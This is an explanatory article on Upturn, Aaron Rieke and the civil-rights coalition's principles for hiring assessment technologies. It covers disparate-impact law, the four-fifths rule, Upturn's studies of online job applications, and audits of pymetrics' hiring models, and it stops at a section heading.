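# Aaron Rieke and Upturn on civil-rights principles for hiring assessment technologies

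## Upturn, hiring software and the law it falls under

Hiring assessment technology is any assessment of job applicants that relies wholly or partly on technology, such as software that grades résumés, a scored game or a video interview. Employers in the United States use it mainly to process large numbers of applications quickly and cheaply. Vendors often also claim that software will treat applicants more fairly than recruiters do. Civil-rights organisations have disputed this, arguing that a program can reject one group far more often than another without anybody intending it. American employment law does cover unintended exclusion, but many of the rules for applying it date from the 1970s, when written tests were the usual concern.

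Upturn is a US nonprofit that studies how technology affects civil rights. Its *Labor and Employment* page lists research reports on hiring tools, testimony to regulators and legislators, and a memo to the Biden administration. Upturn also helped write the "Civil Rights Principles for Hiring Assessment Technologies" (the Principles), which a coalition of 26 organisations published in July 2020.

Aaron Rieke, a lawyer, was Upturn's managing director for most of this work, from 2017 to 2022 according to Upturn's staff page *Aaron Rieke*. Rieke had earlier been an attorney in the privacy division of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection and competition agency. Rieke then returned to the FTC as one of Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya's first four legal appointments, serving as chief of staff and attorney-advisor. Bedoya took office on 16 May 2022 and, according to the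 FTC, served until 18 March 2025. Because Rieke had left Upturn, its later comments on federal enforcement plans for 2023 to 2027 carry the names of other staff.

### The hiring funnel

Upturn published its first long study of hiring software, *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018), on 10 December 2018. Miranda Bogen and Rieke aimed to describe which predictive tools were on the market and how each affected an applicant's chances. They went to industry conferences, read the technical research, and reviewed vendors' product documents and marketing. They preferred the word "prediction" to "artificial intelligence" because the tools all used existing data to forecast something, such as who will click, stay or sell more.

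Rieke and Bogen treated hiring as a funnel with four stages. The first, sourcing, happens before anyone applies. An employer buys an advertisement, and the platform decides which eligible people see it, partly by predicting who will respond. Job boards do something similar. When an employer on ZipRecruiter gives an applicant a "thumbs up", the software looks for similar people who have not applied and prompts them to do so. The company said this doubled the share of applicants who earned a thumbs up, from one in six to one in three. Rieke and Bogen suspected that part of the gain came from the software showing the posting less often to people it rated as poor matches.

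Screening begins once applications arrive. Mya, a chatbot, asks basic questions and can steer a "poor-fit" candidate away from applying. Ideal, a résumé screener, gives each applicant a letter grade from A to D based on the employer's past decisions. Pymetrics sells games that measure traits such as attention span, and its system automatically rejects players who score below a threshold the employer sets.

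The later stages involve fewer people. *Hiring Technologies* (Duarte, Janardan and Rieke, 2021), a set of slides on the same research, defines interviewing as direct interaction with candidates to learn more about them, and selection as the final offer, including background checks and negotiation. Some software makes predictions at these stages too, for example about what salary a candidate will want.

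Rieke and Bogen found that, across the hiring process, predictive tools rarely make the decision to hire someone, but they often automate rejections, and much of this happens early. Having a person make the final decision is therefore limited reassurance. A recruiter may choose freely among the last ten candidates without ever learning who the other four hundred were, and those four hundred may not know that a program was used to assess them.

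The best-known conclusion of *Help Wanted* is that, without active countermeasures, "bias will arise in predictive hiring tools by default". A model learns from examples of success that the employer supplies, usually by identifying its own best-rated workers. If supervisors have rated men more generously than women, the model learns to favor whatever those men have in common. One résumé-screening company found that its model treated the name Jared and high-school lacrosse as strong signs of a good employee. Deleting race and sex from the data does not solve the problem, because other facts are proxies for them. An employer that wanted workers who would stay found that distance from work predicted tenure better than any other variable but also correlated strongly with race.

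Bias can also enter through the recruiter. People tend to give computer output more weight than it deserves, and a ranked list with percentage scores can make two nearly identical applicants look very different.

Rieke and Bogen based this argument on how the tools learn and illustrated it with individual cases. They did not measure how many products on the market disadvantage anyone, or by how much, and they said that outsiders can seldom tell which tools an employer has switched on. They also took the vendors' argument seriously. Human recruiters have long discriminated, so the baseline is poor, and Rieke and Bogen thought that some products might improve on it. These included Textio, which flags wording in job descriptions that may put off one sex, and a LinkedIn feature that keeps the share of women on each page of search results in line with their share of the candidate pool. The words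 "by default" are therefore important to their conclusion, which describes what happens if nobody intervenes and leaves open whether the law gives anybody a reason to.

### A disparate-impact case, step by step

The main federal law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It allows two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a practice that is neutral on its face but disproportionately excludes a protected group. Most complaints about software fit disparate impact.

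The Supreme Court established the disparate-impact theory of discrimination in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had required either a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not make the requirements lawful. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991, after the Court's decision in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) had made such cases harder to win.

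A disparate-impact case that goes to trial now has three stages. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch and is critical of the doctrine, describes them in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

1. **The disparity.** The complainant must show that the employer uses "a particular employment practice" that causes a disparate impact. An unbalanced workforce is not enough; the complainant has to trace the imbalance to a specific practice, such as a résumé screener.
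2. **The employer's defence.** The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent ...". Title VII defines neither phrase.
3. **The less discriminatory alternative.** If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's need with less disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it. How good the alternative has to be is a matter of dispute. The Office of Legal Counsel inserts "equally effective" into its quotation of the statute, in square brackets.

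Hiring software makes the complainant's burden harder to meet. Rieke and Bogen pointed out that many applicants do not know a predictive tool has assessed them, and that those who do rarely have the access or expert witnesses to describe its effects. They would find it even harder to propose a better alternative to a model they cannot inspect. Vendors may claim trade secrecy, and it is uncertain whether Title VII covers them. The statute covers employment agencies as well as employers, but many vendors would say that they merely supply a product. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has usually waited for an individual to complain before investigating.

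### The Uniform Guidelines

Since 1978, employers have looked to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures for answers to technical questions, such as how large a disparity counts and what proves that a test is job related. The EEOC, the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Civil Service Commission adopted the Guidelines jointly. They apply to any "selection procedure", whose definition Rieke, Janardan and colleagues (2021) shorten in *Essential Work* to any process an employer uses as a basis for a hiring decision. The term covers both an unstructured chat with a manager and a machine-learning model. Under the Guidelines, a procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by gathering evidence of its connection to the job.

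The Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence:

- **Criterion validity** is a statistical relation between test scores and some measure of job performance, such as sales or supervisors' ratings. The Guidelines generally look for a correlation that is significant at the 5% level.
- **Content validity** means that the test reproduces a representative part of the work. A typing test for a typist is the textbook case. The Guidelines do not accept this kind of evidence for tests that purport to measure traits like intelligence or personality.
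- **Construct validity** covers tests of an underlying characteristic. The employer has to show that the test really measures the characteristic and also that the characteristic matters for success in the job, which the Guidelines themselves describe as an arduous undertaking.

Machine learning makes criterion validity harder to rely on. A custom-built assessment is built by looking for whatever separates an employer's high performers from the rest, so correlating with performance is close to what it is designed to do. Rieke and Bogen argued that such tools let employers correlate nearly any test with some aspect of performance, and that a correlation reveals little about whether the model has learned a bias. They asked regulators and industrial psychologists to reconsider what "validation" means. If supervisors' ratings are skewed, a model that predicts them well reproduces the skew and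 will still score well in a validity study. The 1978 Guidelines do warn employers about bias in supervisors' ratings, so the criticism is strongest when a vendor reports only a correlation.

Adverse impact has its own yardstick, the four-fifths rule. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get through, and the calculation compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

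Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a warehouse job, and a screening test passes 90 men and 30 women. The women's pass rate is 30% and the men's is 45%, so the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.67. Since this is below 0.8, the federal agencies would generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact.

The ratio takes no account of sample size. With 20 men and 10 women, the same rates mean that 9 men and 3 women pass, and if one more woman passed, the ratio would rise to 0.89. In a pool of many thousands, rates of 45% and 38% give a ratio of 0.84, which is above the threshold even though chance could hardly explain the gap. The Guidelines let agencies discount large differences based on small numbers, and treat smaller differences as adverse impact when they are both statistically and practically significant.

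The four-fifths rule is a guide to when enforcement agencies should take an interest, but courts have not adopted it as the definition of disparate impact. A plurality of the Supreme Court said in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that the rule had been no more than a rule of thumb for courts, and judges often use tests of statistical significance instead. A ratio above 0.8 in the final hiring results does not rule out liability either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Court held that balanced final results are no defence for a test that unlawfully excluded people at an earlier step, and most rejections by hiring software happen at such earlier steps.

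Disability discrimination falls under a different statute, the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Act forbids selection criteria that screen out or tend to screen out even one individual because of a disability, unless the criteria are job related and consistent with business necessity. It also requires employers to make reasonable accommodations. Group statistics are a poor way to detect disability discrimination, because disabilities vary enormously and many applicants do not disclose them. Duarte and colleagues therefore argued that disability discrimination "requires more than quantitative audits".

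### The dispute over the Guidelines in 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the agency's Title VII guidelines, including the Uniform Guidelines, are unconstitutional. The opinion argues mainly that employers who fear liability for unequal results alone will start to adjust decisions by race, because nearly every hiring requirement affects some group more than another. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it.

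Former federal equal-employment officials answered that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. They also argued, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell, that the majority in that case had already reconciled the statute's two kinds of claim. The critics' reading of *Ricci* is the stronger one. The majority ruled against the city under Title VII because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that the exam would have exposed it to liability, and it left disparate-impact law in place.

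The opinion would considerably change the stages of a case. Selection procedures would be presumed job related, and only a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness" could create liability. A vendor that could show any sensible correlation between game scores and sales would face little risk at the second stage. Complainants would then have to win on the alternative, which is the part they are worst placed to prove.

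The Guidelines were still in effect when the Office wrote. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's July 2026 agenda projected a final rule in November that would rescind the Guidelines' interpretive parts, effective January 2027. *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, in Law360, reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already struck references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. None of this repeals the statute, the Office's opinions do not bind courts, and applicants can still sue. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), a commentary for employers in the Daily Report, points out that disparate-impact liability would outlast the Guidelines.

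## What the coalition asked for, and what fifteen job applications showed

The Principles began with a meeting in October 2019. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, hosted it with Upturn, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 national groups. About 50 people attended, including data scientists, technology developers, industrial psychologists, employment lawyers and employers (Yang, 2020, *Ensuring a Future That Advances Equity in Algorithmic Employment Decisions*). Jenny Yang, a former EEOC chair who had moved to the Urban Institute, described the meeting to a House subcommittee on 5 February 2020. By then civil-rights organisations were using the discussions to draw up principles for developers and employers.

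The Leadership Conference and Upturn sent the same subcommittee a letter dated 3 February, which Upturn's website lists as *The Future of Work* (Rieke, Duarte and Janardan, 2020). The heads of the two organisations, Vanita Gupta and Harlan Yu, signed it, and its closing lines list Rieke as one of two contacts. The letter made five "basic recommendations" while drafting was still under way, and all five appear at greater length in the final text.

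The Leadership Conference announced the *Civil Rights Principles for Hiring Assessment Technologies* on 29 July 2020 in *Civil Rights Groups Call for Strong Guardrails in Hiring Assessment Technologies*. The 26 signatories include the ACLU, the NAACP, Lambda Legal, the National Employment Law Project and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit. No employers or technology companies signed, although both had taken part in the October meeting.

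### The five principles

The Principles apply to any organisation that creates, supplies or uses a hiring assessment, so vendors and job-matching sites have duties alongside employers.

The coalition's nondiscrimination principle covers characteristics that Title VII does not, including age, disability, familial status and genetic information. The coalition asks organisations to test their models for discriminatory patterns and, like Rieke and Bogen, says that deleting race and sex from the data is not enough. It also warns that facial and voice analysis can create barriers that older tests did not, because it has proved inaccurate for people of color, for English speakers with non-native accents, and for transgender and nonbinary people. Because statistics cannot rule out discrimination against disabled applicants, the coalition says organisations should also design accessible assessments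 and provide reasonable accommodations.

Job-relatedness means that an assessment should measure traits and skills that are important to the work. An employer should identify these through a job analysis, a systematic study of the knowledge, skills and abilities the position requires, rather than use software to find what its successful workers have in common. The document's most demanding requirement is that "mere correlations" between a trait and supposed job performance should not be enough to justify adverse impact. The Uniform Guidelines accept a significant correlation as one kind of proof, so the coalition asked for more than the federal agencies did.

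Under the principle of notice and explanation, applicants should learn what information an assessment collects and how it affects the decision. Applicants who do not know what a test involves can hardly ask for an accommodation or challenge the result. The coalition also wants applicants to receive timely feedback on their performance. It points to federal credit law, which entitles consumers to a notice giving standard reasons for a decision against them.

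Auditing should happen before and after an employer starts using an assessment, because a model developed on a vendor's data may behave differently with real applicants. Auditors should examine the assessment's content and results, and check whether it is job-related and whether it discriminates. The coalition prefers independent auditors and wants organisations to publish the methods and findings.

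The oversight and accountability principle is addressed to government. Regulators should be able to ask organisations how they build and use assessments, so that enforcement does not depend on applicants' complaints. Public employers should also have to get approval for the assessments they buy.

The five principles are fairly general. The document doesn't specify how large a disparity is unacceptable or how often audits should happen, and it doesn't prohibit any particular technique. A vendor could endorse all five principles and say that its existing checks already satisfied them.

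### Fifteen applications

For *Essential Work*, which Upturn published in May 2021, Rieke and colleagues applied for entry-level jobs such as cashier and warehouse worker. They submitted one application to each of 15 companies that had more than 200,000 US employees, including Walmart, Amazon, Target and McDonald's. They used an author's real name and a generic résumé with a little retail experience. They saved every screen and recorded the web traffic, which sometimes revealed whose software the employer used.

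Eleven of the applications went out in January and February 2020, before the coalition had published the Principles, and the other four in March 2021. The study therefore describes ordinary practice around that time and cannot show whether employers responded to the Principles.

Five of the companies (Amazon, CVS, Home Depot, Walgreens and Walmart) included tests in the online application. Some resembled the work. Walmart asked applicants to make change using as few notes and coins as possible, and Amazon had them stow packages on virtual shelves by color and weight. But all five also gave personality tests. CVS made applicants choose between "It is important to question authority" and a statement about always doing what a manager says. Walmart asked them to choose between saying they had been rude to others at times and saying they were never rude to anyone. Home Depot asked whether littering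 would bother them less in a park that was already dirty.

Rieke and colleagues objected that many of these questions had little apparent connection with the job. That alone is weak evidence, since an odd-looking question may still predict job performance. The earlier research they cited is more persuasive. Meta-analyses have found that personality tests correlate less well with job performance than other kinds of assessment do. Publishers of integrity tests, a related type, reported correlations almost twice as high as those in independent studies. Rieke and colleagues also suspected that questions about authority might help employers avoid union supporters. According to a congressional report, consultants recommended such screening in the 1970s, but the applications don't show why CVS or Walmart asked their questions.

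Applicants with disabilities would have had trouble finding out what help was available. Nine employers gave a phone number or email address for accommodation requests. Walmart put its first notice in the same small print as consent to drug tests and recruiting texts, while CVS told applicants to contact an accommodations team without saying how. Three employers mentioned accommodations immediately before a test, but none explained what the test would involve or what accommodations they might offer, so applicants had to decide whether to ask for help without that information.

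*Essential Work* also recounts the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for an hourly job at a Kroger pharmacy. Behm was rejected and learned from a friend that the personality test was the reason. In 2012 Behm's father filed charges with the EEOC against Kroger and several other employers, which might not have happened if the friend had not explained the rejection. The agency took no public action.

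Most of the 15 companies gave the researchers even less information. Nine never replied, Target and Starbucks sent rejections by email, and four invited the applicant to a next step, which the researchers did not take. When the researchers applied to Walmart a second time, its application center listed the assessment as "FAILED" without showing which of several tests the applicant had failed. Vendors told the researchers that feedback was easy to offer, even at scale.

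Applicants also had to guess what employers wanted. Thirteen companies asked when the applicant could work, but only two showed the shifts they needed to fill. Rieke and colleagues argued that such questions favor people who exaggerate their availability and disadvantage those with children or a second job. Three companies required applicants to state their desired pay without indicating what the job paid.

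The study could not establish much about discrimination itself. A single application shows little about how a company treats applicants in general. The researchers saw the questions on the forms but not how the software scored the answers, so they could not tell which answers led to automatic rejection or whether machine learning played any part. They also did not measure disparities between groups. Yang had cited field experiments in which a nonwhite or foreign-sounding name cut the chance of an interview by 40 to 50%, but those experiments compared applicants with the same qualifications, while Upturn had only one applicant.

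The evidence is much better on notice and explanation, where what matters is what the applicant can see. Some of the largest employers in the country left out most of the information that the coalition wanted applicants to have. Researchers could not obtain the rest from outside, even by recording everything their browser sent and received, which supports the coalition's case for auditors and regulators with access to employers' records.

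Rieke and colleagues recommended that employers give up personality tests and assess applicants only on a job's "essential functions", a term from disability law for its fundamental duties. They conceded that some arbitrariness may be inevitable when an employer has far more qualified applicants than jobs. But they worried that if many large employers used the same arbitrary test, it could shut the same people out of a whole sector. When Duarte and colleagues presented the research to an Illinois task force in November 2021, they suggested that employers also consider open hiring, which means taking people on without screening them.

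### From principles to model rules

In December 2022 six organisations, including Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), turned the Principles into detailed model rules. CDT's *Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures* (2022) thanks Rieke for advice but does not list Rieke as an author. The drafters explained that cities and states had begun to consider laws that failed to implement the Principles or undermined them. The Standards have no legal force unless a legislature or agency adopts them.

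The Standards apply to more than artificial intelligence. They cover any selection procedure that a vendor sells, or that an employer uses on at least 100 workers a year, if its output comes mainly from an automated or standardised process and feeds into an employment decision. A multiple-choice test on paper qualifies, and so would the questionnaires that Upturn encountered. The Standards don't cover an unstructured chat with a manager, although the Uniform Guidelines do.

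The core of the Standards is the audit. Before an employer uses a procedure, an independent auditor with a licence from the enforcement agency would have to:

- identify the essential functions of each position and check that the procedure validly measures the ability to perform them;
- test for adverse impact, using at least one measure of statistical significance and one of effect size;
- look for barriers to disabled applicants; and
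- search for less discriminatory alternatives.

The auditor would repeat the audit for every position at least once a year, and the employer would have to publish a detailed summary each time. A correlation with job performance would count as evidence of validity only if someone could explain why the measured attributes should predict the ability to do the job.

Under Title VII, the complainant has to find a less discriminatory alternative. The Standards would instead require an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact to show that the procedure was the least discriminatory valid method available. For automated procedures, the employer would have to show this to the enforcement agency in advance and obtain its clearance.

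Applicants would receive a short, plain-language disclosure explaining what the procedure measures, how that relates to the job and how to request an accommodation. They could opt out of an automated procedure and choose assessment by a person or a non-automated test, "on equal footing" with everyone else. Applicants rejected by the procedure would get an explanation and a chance to correct mistakes, and a person would have to review any correction before the decision became final.

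The Standards would ban facial and voice analysis, which the Principles had only warned about. They would also ban any procedure that analyses personality, emotional state, body language, gait or pace of speech, or bodily functions such as heart rate. The enforcement agency could add methods to the list of banned methods but not remove those already on it.

The Standards define vendors as employment agencies, which would settle the uncertainty over whether discrimination law applies to them. Vendors would also be jointly and severally liable with the employer, so a successful plaintiff could collect the full damages from either. For several kinds of violation, each member of a successful class action could receive $500 or actual damages, whichever was greater, so a class of 10,000 rejected applicants could receive at least $5 million.

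### Objections from employers and psychologists

Matthew Scherer of CDT presented the Standards to the EEOC at a public hearing on 31 January 2023. Commissioner Keith Sonderling complained that no witness had ever built, sold, bought or had to implement such a program, according to the CHRO Association's *EEOC Hearing Focuses on AI Discrimination*. He was criticising the hearing, but his complaint largely applies to the Standards too, since all six organisations that wrote them are advocacy groups.

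Business groups also argue that the software reduces bias. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, commenting on New York City's proposed audit rules in its *Feedback Letter to NYC DCWP* (2023), called AI an essential tool for employers who want to avoid their own unconscious bias. If so, rules that discourage the software could leave applicants to be judged by people who are more biased. Scherer (2023), in *Confronting the Threat of Employment Discrimination in the Algorithmic Age*, replied that vendors and their allies use such claims to seek weaker legal protections, and called their evidence "generally incomplete at best, and highly misleading at worst".

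The coalition has a weaker answer on cost. Neither the Standards nor Scherer's testimony estimates what the audits would cost, and the Standards would require one for every position. A vendor that sells one test to 50 employers, each using it for four jobs, would have to cover 200 positions every year. The Standards do ease the burden on employers with fewer than 15 workers. For example, the vendor takes over their disclosure duties and is liable if it knowingly sells them a discriminatory procedure.

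In *Testimony of Nancy T. Tippins*, given at the same hearing on behalf of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), Tippins said that finding a large enough sample can be a problem in any validation study. An annual audit for a position that fills only a few vacancies a year might have too little data to detect anything.

It is also unclear who would be competent to audit. The Center for Workplace Compliance's *EEOC Hearing Focuses On Risks In Using Artificial Intelligence In Employment Context* (2023) reported the panel's warning that policies requiring third-party audits lack standards for the auditors. Under the Standards, the enforcement agency would license auditors and approve their methods, but the agency would still have to write the criteria, including how large a disparity counts as adverse impact.

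The scope of the rules gives employers an incentive to go back to unstructured interviews, which would let them avoid annual audits. Applicants would not necessarily gain from the change, because human recruiters have a long record of discrimination, as Rieke and Bogen acknowledged in 2018.

Industrial psychologists agree with the coalition more than one might expect. Tippins testified that a correlation alone does not show that a test is relevant to the job, and that a proper job analysis is needed, which is close to the coalition's position. But Tippins said that testing professionals reject equal outcomes as a definition of fairness and treat a gap between groups as a reason to investigate. The Standards are compatible with that view because they allow a valid procedure with an adverse impact if no less discriminatory method exists.

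The two sides differ more over the existing rules. In *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools*, Tippins, Oswald and McPhail (2021) urged their profession to extend its current testing standards to the new tools. When an executive order put the Uniform Guidelines at risk in 2025, SIOP defended them as a clear, research-based framework. The coalition calls them outdated in its Standards.

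The sharpest disagreement is over the ban on personality tests. Tippins did not discuss the Standards, but thought a video interview could score facial features and voice if the employer showed that they were job related. The Standards would prohibit such scoring regardless of the employer's evidence. Scherer defended the coalition's distrust of personality tools with a line from *Griggs*, that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Scherer argued that tests of generic traits such as "empathy" or "influence" can never meet that requirement.

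*Griggs* does not fully support this argument, because the ruling concerns only tests with a disparate impact. The Uniform Guidelines let employers defend even those tests through construct validity. Low average correlations also do not show that every personality test is useless for every job. The Standards do not define "personality," so it is uncertain whether the ban would cover a test like Walmart's, which asked how an applicant would deal with a customer who wanted an out-of-stock phone.

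A better argument for the ban comes from *Essential Work*, in which Rieke and colleagues pointed out that neither employers nor regulators had worked out an adequate way to detect disability discrimination in hiring tests. Employers could therefore pass every numerical audit while their personality tests kept rejecting people like Behm. Whether that justifies a complete ban depends on how well the non-statistical parts of an audit, such as the review of a test's content and accessibility, would catch such cases. Neither the coalition nor its critics have offered evidence on this.

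## What a vendor's claim to have removed bias does and does not show

"Debiased" has no fixed meaning in the hiring business. Rieke and Bogen noted that some vendors mean only that their software isn't given an applicant's race or sex. Others also compare each group's results and change the software if the gap is too wide. Pymetrics, the maker of assessment games, did both. In a marketing paper, pymetrics (2023) promised to "proactively debias each of our algorithms" and argued that software, unlike a biased recruiter, can at least be corrected.

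Outsiders know more about pymetrics than about most of its competitors. The company let a university team read its source code in 2020, and it later gave other researchers records of more than four million applications. A vendor expecting bad results would have little reason to do either, so pymetrics may well be better than average.

### How pymetrics adjusted its models

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), set out the procedure as it stood in the summer of 2020.

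1. The employer identifies its strong performers in a job, usually 50 to 100 people, and they play twelve games. The games yield 64 measurements of how each person plays, which pymetrics takes as signs of traits such as appetite for risk.
2. Pymetrics trains a model to tell these workers apart from a sample of other people in its database. The training data contain nothing about anyone's race or sex.
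3. A data scientist tries the model on a separate test sample, usually more than 10,000 past players who volunteered their race and sex. The results must satisfy the four-fifths rule both when the top half of scores pass and when only the top 30% do.
4. If the model fails, the data scientist tries other combinations of measurements, looking for one that predicts well with little disparity. If none is good enough, pymetrics asks the employer to reconsider which workers count as strong performers. It deploys nothing until a model passes.

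Suppose the first model passes 50% of the white players in the test sample and 35% of the Black players, a ratio of 0.70, and that most of the gap comes from one measure of reaction time. Without that measure, the model passes 49% of the white players and 41% of the Black players. The ratio rises to 0.84, and pymetrics can deploy the new model. This model may be somewhat worse at recognising people who resemble the employer's best workers, and pymetrics accepts that loss to comply.

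Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, which rules out the simpler fix of lowering the pass mark for Black applicants. Employers must use the same model for every applicant. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the New Haven firefighters' case, the Supreme Court said that an employer may consider race while designing a test, to give everyone a fair chance, but may not throw out the results afterwards without strong evidence of liability, which New Haven lacked.

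Debiasing a model before any applicant plays the games seems to fall on the permitted side of that line. But the Court did not consider a designer who chooses between models by looking at the race of the people each would pass, and an opponent could call that choice a decision based on race. Changing a model already in use is riskier. Pymetrics said it kept testing its models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. A new model for future applicants is arguably just a new test, but rescoring people who had already passed would closely resemble what New Haven did.

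### What equal pass rates leave out

Omitting race and sex is the easiest step to check, but it accomplishes the least. Amazon trained a résumé screener on ten years of applications to a mostly male company. According to CBS News' *New York City wants to restrict artificial intelligence in hiring*, the software marked down résumés that contained the word "women" or named either of two women's colleges. Amazon scrapped the software without using it.

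Games don't record a candidate's college or home address, and Wilson and colleagues found no obvious proxies for race or sex in pymetrics' training data. But they found that groups play differently. Men and women differed significantly on 19 of the 64 measurements under one statistical test and on 30 under another. A model can therefore favor one sex without any data on sex. Pymetrics at least checked for that result, so the objection about proxies is much stronger against a vendor whose only safeguard is leaving traits such as race and sex out of its model.

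Equal pass rates also don't show that a test has anything to do with the job. The vendor of the résumé screener that favored the name Jared and high-school lacrosse could have added other factors until the pass rates evened out, and the screener would still have favored lacrosse players. Choosing applicants by lottery would usually satisfy the four-fifths rule too. Pymetrics' training method leaves room for this error because it compares an employer's strong performers with a general sample of players, not with weaker colleagues in the same job. The method may therefore count any trait the employer's staff happen to share as a sign of talent.

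Rieke expressed similar doubts in the press. In a CNN Business story about AI that screens graduates for jobs, Rieke was "really skeptical that there's real validity there", and told American Banker that "AI is not a panacea or a solution to bias". Upturn quotes both remarks on its website. They are one-line opinions, but outsiders had little evidence to answer them. Pymetrics showed its validation studies in a confidential presentation to Wilson and colleagues, who urged the company to publish the results.

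The test sample consists of people who applied to pymetrics' earlier clients and chose to answer a survey about race and sex, so it may not resemble the people who apply for a particular job. The company reported that more than 75% of players answered, and its data came from 191 countries and a wide range of occupations. That variety is reassuring, but a bank's applicants may still differ from the sample. If they do, a model that passed beforehand can fail at the bank, and the failure will show up only in data on the bank's own applicants.

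Pymetrics' test did not cover disability, since it compared only two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups. The company did adapt its games for players with color-blindness or dyslexia, which probably does more good than a statistical test would. HR Dive reported a deaf Intuit employee's complaint about having to use HireVue's interview platform to apply for a promotion. The employee asked for captions produced by a person, but Intuit allegedly refused and then rejected the employee because of their communication style. HireVue's chief executive called the complaint "entirely without merit" and said that Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment. If the employee's account is right, comparing groups' pass rates would not have revealed the problem.

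Urmila Janardan of Upturn suggested to Bloomberg Law that an assessment becomes more likely to discriminate by disability the farther it strays from the job's essential functions. By that reasoning, abstract games are a riskier way to assess typists than a typing test, even if different groups pass the games at similar rates.

### A fair average can hide an unfair job

A vendor that sells to many employers also has to decide which results to count together. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of software that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each job, the numbers might look like this:

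| Job | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.83 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 95 of 200 | 0.95 |

The finance job fails the four-fifths rule, and the gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The two jobs combined pass easily because the warehouse results cancel out most of the difference, but Black applicants for the finance job still face the full gap.

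*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in pymetrics' records. The study analysed about 4.2 million applications made between December 2018 and December 2022 to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Pymetrics' researchers had published a similar pooled analysis and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

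When Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, they found that 10.62% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions received nearly 40,000 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all the applications they submitted. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone through. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions had an adverse impact, and those positions received 14.74% of their applications.

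The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data on race, not of all 1,746. The researchers counted a position only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for testing so many positions at once. Without the correction, the share would be 17.6%. About 60% of applicants had not given their race, so the researchers expected their totals to be too low. But they tested only whether a gap existed, not whether the true ratio was below 0.8, so they may have counted a few borderline positions by chance.

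Adverse impact alone does not prove unlawful discrimination, because an employer can defend a test as job related. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, and they could not tell whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. Many applicants lived outside the United States, where Title VII may not apply. Stanford HAI's summary goes further than the paper by describing the positions with adverse impact as ones where the software "discriminated".

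The criticism of pooling is stronger, because adverse impact is assessed job by job under the Uniform Guidelines. When an employer's own numbers are too small to be reliable, the Guidelines, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), allow results from a longer period or from use in similar circumstances elsewhere. But a warehouse and a bank are hardly similar circumstances, and pymetrics' positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications each, which is not a small sample.

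Models that had passed before launch most likely failed afterwards because real applicants differed from the test sample. But some employers had customised versions, and the researchers' cut-off was not always the one an employer used. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, reported that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

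The records also bear on a fear Rieke and colleagues raised in *Essential Work*, that many employers using the same arbitrary test could shut out the same people. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one company. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment with 108 large employers that did not all rely on one vendor, the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was about what would be expected by chance.

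When pymetrics rescored 939 applicants against 495 models, every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But most people apply to only a few jobs, so some could still be rejected by every model they face. The four-fifths rule would not detect this, because those people need not belong to the same group.

### What the vendors have in their favor

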